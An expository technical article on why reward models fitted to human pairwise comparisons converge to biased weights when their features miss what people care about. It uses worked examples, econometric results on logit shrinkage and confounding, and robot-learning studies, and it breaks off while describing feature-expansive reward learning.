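# Persistent bias in reward learning from human preferences when the features are wrong

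## How a reward model is fitted to comparisons, and when more data cannot correct it

Reward learning from human preferences is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a goal from people's choices. People see two options, such as two answers from a chatbot or two movements of a robot arm, and mark the one they prefer. Each pair, with the person's choice, is a comparison. A program then fits a reward model, a function that gives every option a score, so that preferred options tend to score higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots, a further step trains the system to produce options that score well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that an observer can learn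 someone's goals from their behaviour.

Reward models are fitted to comparisons because people can often tell which of two options is better even when they could not write down a formula for "better". The model still needs a formula, and it computes each option's score from features, which are measurable properties of the option. These features may differ from the properties that drove people's choices. More comparisons of the same kind do not fix that mismatch, so the fit settles on a wrong reward even as the error bars around it shrink.

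### From choices to scores

The simplest reward model is linear. It multiplies each feature of an option by a weight and adds the results. This is written r(a) = θᵀφ(a), where φ(a) is the list of features of option a and θ is the list of weights. In robotics, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) adds up features over every state along a movement. It allows features that engineers design by hand, that a program learns, or that a language model supplies from a task description. For chatbots, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use as features the numbers that a pretrained language model produces just before its last layer. They hold these features fixed and fit only the weights, which is a simplification because developers often train the rest of the network too.

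The Bradley-Terry model turns scores into choice probabilities. It puts the probability that a person prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises relative to the other. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Zermelo's 1928 work on chess; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. It is still a standard assumption in RLHF, according to *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026).

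A reward model might score answers to a maths question on two features, the number of worked examples and the number of mistakes, with weights of 1 and −0.5. Answer A has one worked example and one mistake, so it scores 0.5. Answer B has neither and scores 0. The predicted probability that someone prefers A is σ(0.5), or about 62%. Doubling both weights increases the gap in scores to 1 and the probability to about 73%. The weights therefore reflect how consistently people choose as well as what they care about.

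To fit the weights, a program looks for the values that make the observed labels most probable (maximum likelihood). This is the same as minimising the logistic loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed label. If the person in the example picks A, the loss is 0.47; if they pick B, it is 0.97. The calculation uses only the difference between the two options' features, so the linear case is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces this approach back to Springall in 1973.

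### What the fit converges to when no weights are right

Suppose now that no weights reproduce people's choices. Let z be a pair of options, x(z) the difference between their features, and p*(z) the actual probability that a person picks the first option. The comparison distribution μ describes how often labelers see each kind of pair.

The limit of the fit depends on a measure of the discrepancy between probabilities, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a choice between two options, with actual probability p and predicted probability q, it is

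D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. An actual probability of 0.8 and a prediction of 0.6 give about 0.09.

A classic result in econometrics, from White's (1982) *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, is that the maximum likelihood estimate still converges to a well-defined limit when the assumed model is false. That limit is the member of the assumed family with the smallest KL divergence from the process that produced the data, which may or may not be what the analyst wanted to estimate. Shalizi, in *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, a review of White's later book, describes this as settling for the best approximation to the truth, and adds that it would be "stupid" to assume that correct models are at all common.

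Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the version that applies to comparisons. The expected Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the KL divergence between actual and predicted choice probabilities, averaged over the comparison distribution. The limiting weights, θ_μ, are therefore the weights that minimise

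E_μ[ D(p*(z) ‖ σ(x(z)ᵀθ)) ],

where E_μ stands for the average over pairs drawn from μ.

Calculus turns this into an equation. The expected loss on a single pair is −p* ln σ(xᵀθ) − (1 − p*) ln(1 − σ(xᵀθ)). The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so differentiating the two terms with respect to θ gives −p*(1 − σ)x and (1 − p*)σx, which add up to −(p* − σ)x. At the minimum, the average of this quantity over all pairs is zero:

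E_μ[(p*(z) − σ(x(z)ᵀθ)) x(z)] = 0.

The loss is convex, so any solution is a minimum. The solution is unique if the feature differences between the compared pairs span the feature space.

The bracket is the error in the predicted choice for pair z. The equation requires these errors, multiplied by the feature difference, to cancel on average, but each error need not be zero. If some weights make every error zero, they solve the equation for any μ. If none do, errors in opposite directions have to balance, and μ determines how much each counts, so weights that solve the equation for one mix of pairs generally don't solve it for another.

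Mistakes aside, suppose that people judging the maths answers value the first worked example at 1 and the second at 0. Answers with one or two examples then both have a true reward of 1, and people prefer either to an answer with none 73% of the time. The reward model, however, counts examples and gives each the same weight.

- If labellers see only pairs of none against one, the weight converges to 1.
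- If they see only none against two, it converges to 0.5.
- If they see both kinds equally often, it converges to 0.61.

With the even mix, the predicted probability is 65% for one example, which is 8 points too low, and 77% for two examples, which is 4 points too high. The 4-point error counts double because the feature difference is 2 in that case, so the two errors cancel.

*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) defines misspecification by this dependence. A regression is well specified only if its target does not change with the distribution of the inputs. For ordinary linear regression, *Models as Approximations I* (2014) shows that the fitted coefficients depend on that distribution exactly when the true average response is nonlinear. This suggests refitting the reward model on a differently chosen set of pairs and checking whether the weights change by more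 than chance would explain. Such a change is evidence that the model is misspecified. Finding no such change is weaker evidence that it is well specified, because both sets may lack the pairs that would reveal the fault.

### Sampling error and persistent bias

Let θ̂ be the weights fitted to n comparisons and θ* the true weights on the same features, where such weights exist. Then

θ̂ − θ* = (θ̂ − θ_μ) + (θ_μ − θ*).

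The difference θ̂ − θ_μ is sampling error, which arises because there are only n labels. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive that the spread of θ̂ around θ_μ is proportional to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many comparisons cut it to a tenth. The difference θ_μ − θ* is persistent bias, which does not depend on n. When the features are right, this bias is zero, and Zhu and colleagues bound the sampling error, measured along the directions in which the compared pairs differ, by a constant times √(d/n), where d is the number of features.

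In the maths example with the even mix, the standard error of the weight is about 0.15 after 100 comparisons and 0.015 after 10,000. With 10,000 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.58 to 0.64. A first worked example is really worth 1 and a second is worth 0, so the interval excludes both true values. White showed that standard statistical tests are invalid under misspecification. Corrected standard errors exist for this situation, but they correct only the interval's width and do not move its centre.

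Pukdee and colleagues demonstrated the split in a simulation with 16 synthetic items. They trained small neural networks on two sets of labels. One set followed a Bradley-Terry model, and the other followed a pattern that no scores could reproduce but whose closest Bradley-Terry approximation was that same model. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points with the first set and from 10.2 to 6.6 points with the second. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases.

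The floor is probably slightly below 6.6, since the error was still falling slowly. A thousandfold increase in data should divide a pure 1/√n error by about 32, but here it divided the error on the Bradley-Terry labels by only 2.5. The square-root rule therefore looks like a rough guide at best for neural networks. The fault in this simulation was in the pattern of the labels rather than in the features, but both faults lead to the same projection onto the nearest available model.

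### Weights, predicted choices, rankings and policies

A persistent bias can appear in the reward model's weights, its predicted choices, its ranking of options, or the policy, which is the rule by which the trained system acts. Some of these can be wrong while others are right, so how much the bias matters depends on which one is examined.

If two features always rise and fall together in the compared pairs, a fit can shift weight from one to the other without changing its predictions on such pairs, so the weights can be badly wrong even when the predicted choice probabilities are accurate. A model can also rank options correctly when those probabilities are wrong. Sun and colleagues argue that picking the best of several responses requires only the correct order, so a reward model can learn any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward. The model orders two options correctly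 whenever the error in their score difference is smaller than the true difference, so near-ties are the first to flip.

A correct ranking does not always give a correct policy. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10, and the learned scores are 0, 1 and 1.5. The order is right, but a system choosing between the middle outcome for certain and an even gamble on the other two will take the middle outcome, because the gamble's average learned score is only 0.75. The gamble is actually worth 5 on average. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the general point that knowing only the order of outcomes is not enough to find the best policy in environments with chance events.

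Regret is a natural measure of harm to decisions. It is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. In the maths example, an assistant trained on the learned weight of 0.61 will write two worked examples where one would do. Its regret is zero, because people do not mind the second. Now suppose that each example after the first lowers the true reward by 0.1. With the same even mix of pairs, the limiting weight drops only to 0.57. An assistant free to write ten examples writes ten, and its regret is 0.9. The learned reward predicts preferences on the compared pairs about as well as before, but regret is higher because the policy has moved far outside those pairs.

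### When the bias does vanish

The bias goes away with more data if the inputs contain everything that affects the choices, the model class grows with the data so that it can approximate the true reward ever more closely, and the pairs cover the options that the reward will later rank.

For neural reward models, Sun and colleagues prove that the learned reward converges to the true one, up to an additive constant, with enough comparisons across the space of embeddings (the lists of numbers by which a language model represents a text). The proof relies on the true reward being a sufficiently smooth function of the embedding. A more flexible model would fix the maths example, which only needs a separate weight for the second worked example. But no amount of flexibility helps if people were reacting to something that the embedding leaves out.

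Even when the features are right, the comparisons can leave out some pairs of options. Pukdee and colleagues' guarantee for correctly specified models applies only to pairs that the comparison distribution includes. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options and a particular way of sampling pairs. In this problem, always choosing the highest-scoring option has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n above one, while a policy that lowers the scores of options with little data has regret that shrinks as 1/√n.

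There is also some evidence from real data. Pukdee and colleagues fitted linear reward models to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, using fixed features from a Llama language model, and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following comparisons. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of test pairs correctly, compared with 74% and 75% for two models trained on datasets that emphasise safety and 78% for one trained on the SHP dataset. Coverage alone does not explain these differences, because SHP scored higher than UltraFeedback on the study's measure of coverage. The test labels also came from another reward model, not from people. Because the number of comparisons was fixed, the experiment measures the effect of poor coverage at only one sample size and does not show how much additional data would help.

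Label noise does not by itself cause persistent bias. Two people may label the same pair differently, and so may one person on two days, but the Bradley-Terry model allows for this. Random disagreement is part of p*(z), and it averages out with enough labels. Skalse and colleagues show that noise can even be useful when it is logistic, because we can then infer how much better one option is from the frequency of each choice, whereas from noiseless labels we can infer only which is better. Noise causes persistent bias when its distribution differs from the one the model assumes, or when it depends on something systematic that the model leaves out.

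No number of comparisons can determine the reward's arbitrary constant, because adding 10 to every score leaves all the differences between scores unchanged. It also leaves the best option the same. Skalse and colleagues treat such ambiguity as harmless whenever all the rewards compatible with the data lead to the same result in use. The true reward is still among the candidates when the constant is undetermined, but under misspecification the model class may not contain it.

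### Kinds of mismatch

Casper and colleagues call the standard approach "doubly-misspecified" because it is difficult to represent one person's values with a reward function, and a single function cannot represent a diverse society. Part of this problem is the mismatch between features and choices, which takes several forms.

- A feature is missing when people respond to a property that the reward model does not compute.
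- A feature is distorted when the reward model measures the right property inaccurately or on the wrong scale, as in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), where the learner computes features from approximate beliefs about a state that it cannot observe.
- A feature is irrelevant but correlated when it accompanies what people like in the comparisons without being the reason they like it, which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents as a spurious component added to the true reward.
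- Context is hidden when the labels depend on something outside the reward model's inputs, such as who the annotator is.
- The model class is too narrow when the features contain the right information but the function that combines them is too simple to use it.

These overlap in practice: leave out a feature that people care about, and a correlated one usually picks up some of its weight.

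## One missing feature: a worked example with four ways of choosing comparisons

Suppose a person compares answers to factual questions and cares only about whether an answer has a clear layout (feature a) and whether it is correct (feature b). Each feature is 1 if the answer has the property and 0 otherwise, and the true reward is a + 2b. The reward model can measure layout but cannot check facts. Its score is therefore w × a, and fitting it means finding only the weight w.

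The person is the same throughout, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Only the selection of pairs changes.

### Four sets of pairs

In three of the sets, the two answers always differ on both features. In an agreeing pair, one answer is clear and correct and the other is neither. The clear answer leads by 1 + 2 = 3, so the person picks it with probability σ(3), or 95%. In a conflicting pair, one answer is clear but wrong and the other is unclear but correct. The clear answer's lead is 1 − 2 = −1, so the person picks it with probability σ(−1), or 27%. Let q be the share of agreeing pairs.

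The reward model cannot tell these pairs apart. Layout differs by 1 in both, so it predicts the same probability σ(w) for the clear answer every time. The equation for the limiting weights then says only that σ(w) must equal the overall share of pairs in which the person picks the clear answer. This gives

w = logit[qσ(3) + (1 − q)σ(−1)],

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the inverse of σ.

In the fourth set, both answers in each pair have the same b, so both are correct or both are wrong, and only the layout differs. The person picks the clear answer with probability σ(1), and the limiting weight is exactly 1.

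| Pairs shown | How often the person picks the clear answer | Limiting weight on a |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9 | 88% | 2.03 |
| q = 0.5 | 61% | 0.45 |
| q = 0.1 | 34% | −0.68 |
| Matched on b | 73% | 1.00 |

A clear layout is worth 1 to this person in every row. At q = 0.9, clear answers are usually correct, so the learned reward attributes the value of correctness to layout. At q = 0.1, they are usually wrong, and the learned reward penalises clear layout even though the person likes it. The learned weight on layout becomes negative when q falls below about 0.34. At q = 0.68 the limiting weight happens to be 1, so a correct weight does not prove that the pairs were well chosen.

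More data does not correct the estimate. With n comparisons, the standard error of w is 1/√(np(1 − p)), where p is the share of pairs in which the person picks the clear answer. At q = 0.1 this is about 0.21 with 100 comparisons and 0.02 with 10,000, so the 95% confidence interval narrows from roughly (−1.09, −0.26) to (−0.72, −0.63). Both intervals exclude zero and the true value of 1, so an analyst would be confident of the wrong sign after only 100 comparisons. Testing on new pairs from the same mix would not expose the problem, because the person does pick the clear answer in 34% of them.

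Larger simulations show the same pattern. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted Bradley-Terry models to simulated judgments that depended partly on the responses' order, their length and the model family that wrote them. When the fit left out these influences, its 95% intervals contained the true win probability 55% of the time with 1,000 judgments and 36% with 10,000. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) simulated contests with an effect similar to home advantage. A fit that ignored this effect did not become more accurate as the number of competitors grew, even though every new competitor met all the others.

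### A clear wrong answer against an unclear correct one

Matched pairs give the right weight on layout, but the reward model still ranks a conflicting pair in the wrong order because its score leaves out the 2 points for correctness. The clear wrong answer has a true reward of 1 and the unclear correct one has 2. With w = 1, their learned scores are 1 and 0. The model therefore predicts that the person will pick the wrong answer 73% of the time, but they actually pick it 27% of the time.

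The weight of −0.68 ranks this pair correctly, but it also ranks an unclear, wrong answer above a clear, correct one. No value of w ranks both kinds of pair correctly, because the score depends only on layout.

The less harmful weight therefore depends on which pairs the model will later rank. Suppose a system always picks the higher-scoring of two answers, and a share q of its pairs agree. With any positive weight, it errs on the conflicting pairs and loses 1 each time, so its average regret is 1 − q. With a negative weight, it errs on the agreeing pairs and loses 3 each time, so its average regret is 3q. A positive weight is better when q is above 0.25.

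But the fitted weight doesn't switch sign there. At q = 0.3 the limiting weight is −0.10, which gives a regret of 0.9, while any positive weight would give 0.7. This happens even though the system faces exactly the mix of pairs used in the fit. The cause is that σ flattens as the lead grows. A lead of 1 moves the choice probability 23 points away from even, and a lead of 3 moves it 45 points, only about twice as far.

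### Shrinkage and reversal in logit and probit

Econometricians know both errors from models of yes-or-no outcomes. Logit is their name for logistic regression, and probit is the same model with the cumulative normal distribution in place of σ. Both models treat a choice as the sign of a hidden sum, here x_a + 2x_b + noise, where x_a and x_b are the differences between the two options. Doubling every term leaves all the choices unchanged, so the data cannot determine the scale of the sum. Logit sets the scale by fixing the noise variance at π²/3, about 3.29.

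If the analyst leaves out x_b, its contribution becomes part of the noise. The noise is now larger, but logit still sets its variance to 3.29, which scales down everything else. When x_b is independent of x_a, the remaining weights shrink by a factor of about

1/√(1 + w_b²v/3.29),

where w_b is the weight of the omitted feature and v is the variance of its difference. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, credits this argument to Yatchew and Griliches, who published it in 1985. Ordinary linear regression has no such problem, since an independent variable can be left out without changing the expected coefficients of the others.

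When q = 0.5, the bias is pure shrinkage, because which answer is clearer is then unrelated to which is correct. The formula predicts a weight of 0.67, but the actual limit is 0.45. The formula accounts for the variance of the omitted term but not the shape of its distribution, and a term equally likely to be +2 or −2 is distributed very differently from logistic noise. Cramer found a smaller discrepancy in simulations where the formula predicted 0.70 and a two-valued omitted variable gave 0.61. That was the largest discrepancy among the six distributions tried. Liu and colleagues derive a factor that suits two-valued effects better. If a hidden advantage of size h is equally likely to favour either option, the weight is multiplied by about 1 − tanh²(h/2) when the options are otherwise nearly equal. For h = 2, this factor is 0.42.

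The layout coefficient can change sign only if layout is correlated with correctness. Suppose the person could report the reward difference as a number, and the analyst ran a linear regression on layout alone. A lead of 1 on layout comes with an average lead of 2q − 1 on correctness, so the coefficient would be 1 + 2(2q − 1), which is 2.6, 1 and −0.6 for the three mixes. Most of the swing from 2.03 to −0.68 is therefore ordinary confounding, in which the layout coefficient absorbs the value of correctness. The logistic curve changes each number somewhat further. *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit* proposes a way to separate confounding from rescaling, with a significance test for each, but the method requires measuring the omitted variable.

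At q = 0.1, the example shows Simpson's paradox, where a relationship that holds within every group reverses in the total. Among pairs with the same difference in correctness, being the clearer answer raises the chance of being picked by 22 percentage points, from 73% to 95% or from 5% to 27%. But across all pairs, the person picks the clearer answer only 34% of the time. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) describes the same reversal for the coefficients of a linear regression. *Odds are the sign is right* (2023) proves that when a yes-or-no outcome shows the paradox in this strong form, the least-squares slope also changes sign when the omitted variable is added to the regression.

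### Is a shrunken weight wrong?

Wooldridge's 2002 textbook contains a good reply to the worry about shrinkage. It shows that, for probit, omitting an independent, normally distributed variable does not distort the average effects of the others. A feature's average effect is how much the choice probability rises when that feature increases slightly, averaged over the omitted variable. Because a sum of independent normal variables is also normal, the omitted term and the noise together are still normal noise. The smaller model is therefore a correct probit for the average probabilities, with smaller weights. Wooldridge argues in a later chapter, *Unobserved Heterogeneity and Estimation of Average Partial Effects* (2005), that looking at average effects resolves the scaling problem.

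Logit has no equally neat proof, so Cramer simulated it. Each of 100 runs had 3,000 observations and two independent normal features with true weights of 1. Dropping one feature cut the average estimate of the other's weight from 1.000 to 0.664, but its average effect on the predicted probability stayed at 0.129. A smaller weight moves the predicted probabilities towards one half, where the logistic curve is steepest, and the steeper slope offsets the smaller weight.

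The same thing happens in the example at q = 0.5. Averaged over correctness, changing an answer from the less clear to the clearer of the pair raises its chance of being picked from 39% to 61%. A weight of 0.45 predicts exactly this, while a weight of 1 would predict a rise from 27% to 73%. So 0.45 is the better weight for forecasting choices without knowing which answers are correct.

The reply does not always hold, even when the omitted variable is independent of the included ones. Norton (2012), in *Log Odds and Ends*, reproduced the result for many distributions but found that it fails when the omitted variable is highly skewed. *Is neglected heterogeneity really an issue in binary and fractional regression models?* reports that average effects are preserved in logit models but can be biased in probit models, which suggests that Wooldridge's normality assumption matters.

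It also does not justify the weight of −0.68. That weight correctly predicts choices for pairs drawn from the same mix, but a system trained on it will make its answers less clear without making them more correct. Each such change lowers the true reward by 1 point.

### When shrinkage changes what a system does

If a system simply picks the highest-scoring option, shrinking every weight by the same factor changes nothing. Chatbot training usually works differently. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers start from a capable model and maximise the reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one, which they call the reference. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, recall the exact solution:

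π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained policy gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the same probability for the reference policy. The trained policy depends on r and β only through r/β, so the scale of the reward now affects behaviour.

Suppose the reference policy gives clear and unclear answers equally often, and correctness is independent of layout. A clear answer has a true reward 1 higher on average. With β = 1, optimizing the true reward would give 73% clear answers, while the shrunken weight of 0.45 gives 61%, which lowers average true reward by 0.12. The loss is only about 0.01 at β = 0.1, because both policies almost always give the clear answer. It is also about 0.01 at β = 10, because neither policy moves far from the reference. Shrinkage lowers true reward most when the penalty is about as large as the differences in reward.

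Shrinkage is also easy to undo. A weight of 0.45 with β = 0.45 gives the same policy as a weight of 1 with β = 1, so developers who try several values of β and keep the one with the best results correct for shrinkage even if they don't know about it. Kruzhilov (2026) notes a similar trade-off in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, for a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons. The penalty and the noise scale of the labels enter that method's loss only as a ratio.

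Uniform shrinkage is harmful mainly when the developers fix β in advance, or add the learned reward to another term with its own fixed scale, such as a penalty per word. Uneven shrinkage is harder to fix, because no single β corrects all of it. Suppose the compared answers to arithmetic questions are always matched on correctness, while on history questions correctness varies independently of layout. A reward model that can recognise the topic will learn a layout weight of 1 for arithmetic and 0.45 for history.

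Small rewards may also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the training signal vanishes as the variance of the penalised reward falls. The penalty is zero at the start of training, so multiplying the rewards by 0.45 cuts this variance to about a fifth. A policy that trains for a fixed number of steps could then stop well short of the solution above.

Lowering β increases the harm from a reversed sign. With a weight of −0.68, the policy gives clear answers 34% of the time at β = 1 but about 0.1% of the time at β = 0.1.

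### Matched pairs as a remedy

Matching fixes both the shrinkage and the sign, because a feature that never differs within a pair cannot affect the choice. Norton makes a similar point about medical studies of identical twins. Because genes, age and much else are held constant, the logit coefficient for a treatment is larger than in a study of unrelated people. Ferrara and colleagues apply matching to annotators who favour some attribute, such as length. In their model, the bias drops out when both responses have the attribute or both lack it, so these pairs isolate quality.

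Exact matches on something like length are scarce, so in practice matching is approximate. In one of their datasets, Ferrara and colleagues count a response as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Two responses of 100 and 140 words would therefore count as matched, and any effect of the extra 40 words would stay in the comparison.

Another approach is to write pairs for the purpose. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) generates pairs of answers that differ mainly in one attribute that ought to matter. The rewriting can accidentally change other properties too, so the method adds pairs labelled as ties. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) also uses ties, but for reward models that have learned to rely on an irrelevant feature. In each tied pair, the two responses differ in that feature but are equal in everything that should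 matter, and each wins half the time. Such a pair has no effect if the model already scores the two responses equally.

Reweighting existing comparisons takes less work than collecting new ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how each pair in a public preference dataset affects a reward model's reliance on surface cues, then retrains the model with a different weight on each pair. In the example, this amounts to changing q. Reweighting the q = 0.9 set until agreeing and conflicting pairs count equally would lower the limiting weight from 2.03 to 0.45, removing the confounding but not the shrinkage.

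All of these methods require some control over b, and matched pairs contain no information about what b is worth. If the developers can measure b, adding it to the reward model is better. The fitted weights must then satisfy w_a + w_b = 3 for agreeing pairs and w_a − w_b = −1 for conflicting ones, so they equal the true weights, 1 and 2, for any q strictly between 0 and 1. An extreme q makes one kind of pair rare, but this reduces only precision, and more comparisons fix that. Matching is most useful when people can hold b constant but can't measure it, for instance by editing the layout of an answer whose facts nobody has checked.

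## A robot arm that lacks the feature its teacher cares about

In the layout example, the weight of −0.68 correctly predicted how often the person would pick the clear answer but had the wrong sign. Steinhardt and Evans raised the same worry about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from their behaviour. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their days correctly. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but a small mistake about how the work leads to the goal may pull it below 99%. Anyone selecting models by accuracy would then pick the wrong one. The wrong model also fails once a shortcut to the goal appears, because it predicts that the person will carry on with the boring work.

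Finer detail might still reveal the goal, since people study differently for an exam than for fun. Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable, but point out that simple models of word sequences long predicted text better than the grammar-based models that linguistic theory favoured. This is only an analogy, but it shows that the more faithful model can predict less accurately.

They also ran a small simulation in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. A learner that assumes she plans rationally, apart from random noise, is very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the task. When she does the work, the estimate returns to roughly where it began, because the learner now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A learner that allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

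### How a Bayesian learner becomes sure of a wrong hypothesis

Alice's case involves a wrong model of how people choose, while *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) covers a missing feature. The robot arm in this study had seven joints and carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The program scored each movement on three features: the movement's speed, the cup's distance from the table, and the cup's closeness to a laptop. Someone who wants the cup kept away from their body cares about a feature the program lacks.

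A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for each hypothesis, which here is a set of weights on the three features. After each demonstration, it multiplies that probability by how likely the demonstration was under the hypothesis, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The rescaling hides how poorly every hypothesis fits the demonstrations. If a demonstration has a probability of 3 in a billion under "avoid the laptop" and 2 in a billion under "stay near the table", only their ratio, 1.5, affects the result. Starting from even odds, ten such demonstrations raise the probability of the laptop hypothesis to 98%, and twenty raise it to 99.97%.

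On average, the logarithm of that ratio is the difference between the two hypotheses' KL divergences from the person's actual behavior. Belief therefore concentrates on the closest available hypothesis, as the maximum likelihood fit does. Keeping a full probability distribution over the weights does not prevent this, because the distribution only represents uncertainty about which listed hypothesis is best.

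### Learning less from input that no hypothesis explains

The remedy of Bobu and colleagues starts from the usual model of a noisy demonstrator. The probability of a movement with features Φ is proportional to

exp(−β θᵀΦ),

where θᵀΦ is now a cost, so lower is better. At β = 0 the person moves at random, and as β grows they come closer to perfect. Most earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimated it along with the weights and read it as a measure of confidence that the features can explain the input.

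1. They fix the length of θ at 1. Otherwise, doubling θ and halving β would change nothing, and the size of β would be meaningless.
2. They compute the probability of each demonstration for every combination of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. A sample of 1,500 movements stands in for all the things the person could have done.
3. If some weights make the person look nearly optimal, probability gathers there at a high β. If none do, it moves to low values of β, where every θ predicts almost the same behaviour, and the belief about the weights stays close to where it started.

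The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input and carry on.

Physical corrections need a faster method, because the person pushes the arm while it is moving. The program compares the push with the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and its estimate of β is inversely proportional to the difference between their squared strengths. Suppose a push of strength 1 straight down would have brought the cup just as close to the table. The difference is 0.21 for a push of strength 1.1 and 3 for a push of strength 2, so the stronger push gives a β about 14 times lower. The stronger push is mostly sideways, so the person is probably not trying to change the cup's height.

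The program converts β into a probability p that the known features explain the push, and updates the weights by

θ_new = θ − αp(Φ_pushed − Φ_planned),

where α is the learning rate and the bracket is the change in features that the push caused. The standard update has p = 1 for every push. With p near zero, the weights barely move.

### What happened when people taught the arm

People in these experiments gave only demonstrations and physical corrections. In the first study, 12 people guided the arm by hand from a cupboard shelf to the table, past the laptop. When they tried to keep clear of the laptop, the learner became highly confident in the right weights from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, it spread probability almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β. Pooling the 12 demonstrations lowered β further, so more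 data made the learner less confident, which is the desired behavior.

The method worked less well from a different starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and one such demonstration was enough to give high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop, which kept the pooled confidence down. If everyone had taken a path that avoided both, the data would not have exposed the mistake. This is the same confounding as in the layout example, where clear answers were usually correct.

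There were also false alarms. The table feature adds up the cup's distance from the table over the whole movement, so the best path drops to the table at once and stays there. People lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked poorly explained even though the right feature was available. It took all 12 demonstrations to identify the correct weights.

For corrections, Bobu and colleagues first collected single pushes from 12 more people to learn which values of β go with explained and unexplained pushes. Explained pushes had significantly higher values. Unexplained pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a program that learns from every push would have changed weights that nobody meant to change.

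Another 12 people then corrected the arm on four tasks. It carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each fault, the program had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers showed participants the movement to teach, so everyone had the same goal. When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the arm's movement significantly closer to the desired one than the standard update did (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two methods did equally well. Participants reported less unintended learning with β estimation, but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. These ratings fit the method's design, which limits the damage from a missing feature but does not add the feature.

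### What carries over to comparisons

Bobu and colleagues expected the principle to extend to comparisons but did not test this. Some of it carries over directly. With only two options, the demonstrator model becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability σ(βθᵀx) if θ now weights rewards. An ordinary fit already estimates β as the length of the fitted weight vector.

That makes confidence a poor warning of a missing feature. In the layout example, β would be 2.03 when 90% of the pairs agree, 0.45 when half do and 0.68 when 10% do. Confidence is therefore highest when the layout weight has absorbed the most value from correctness, and it is higher when that weight has the wrong sign (10% agreement) than when it has only shrunk (50%).

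A comparison also carries much less information than a demonstration. A demonstration is one path out of an enormous number, so even a single one can look very improbable under every hypothesis. A comparison has only two possible answers, and random guessing already gives each a probability of one half. Estimating β therefore takes many labels, and a low value could result from a careless annotator just as well as from a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues concede that their method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of human noise.

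Repeated labels can help here. With an even mix of agreeing and conflicting pairs, the reward model predicts that the person will pick the clear answer 61% of the time in every pair. If the person were just noisy, repeated labels would come out near 61% for each pair. Instead they would come out near 95% for some pairs and 27% for others, which points to something the model does not measure. (People may remember their earlier answers, so the repeats would need some distance between them.)

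More flexible models make detection harder. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem because, in a rich enough hypothesis space, some wrong hypothesis will usually explain any small set of inputs. Only a large and varied set can rule out all the wrong hypotheses. Neural reward models have this flexibility, and may also rely on irrelevant features.

### Teaching the missing feature by hand

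Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, had people teach the robot the missing feature directly. When β falls below a threshold, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and asks for feature traces. To teach distance from the laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

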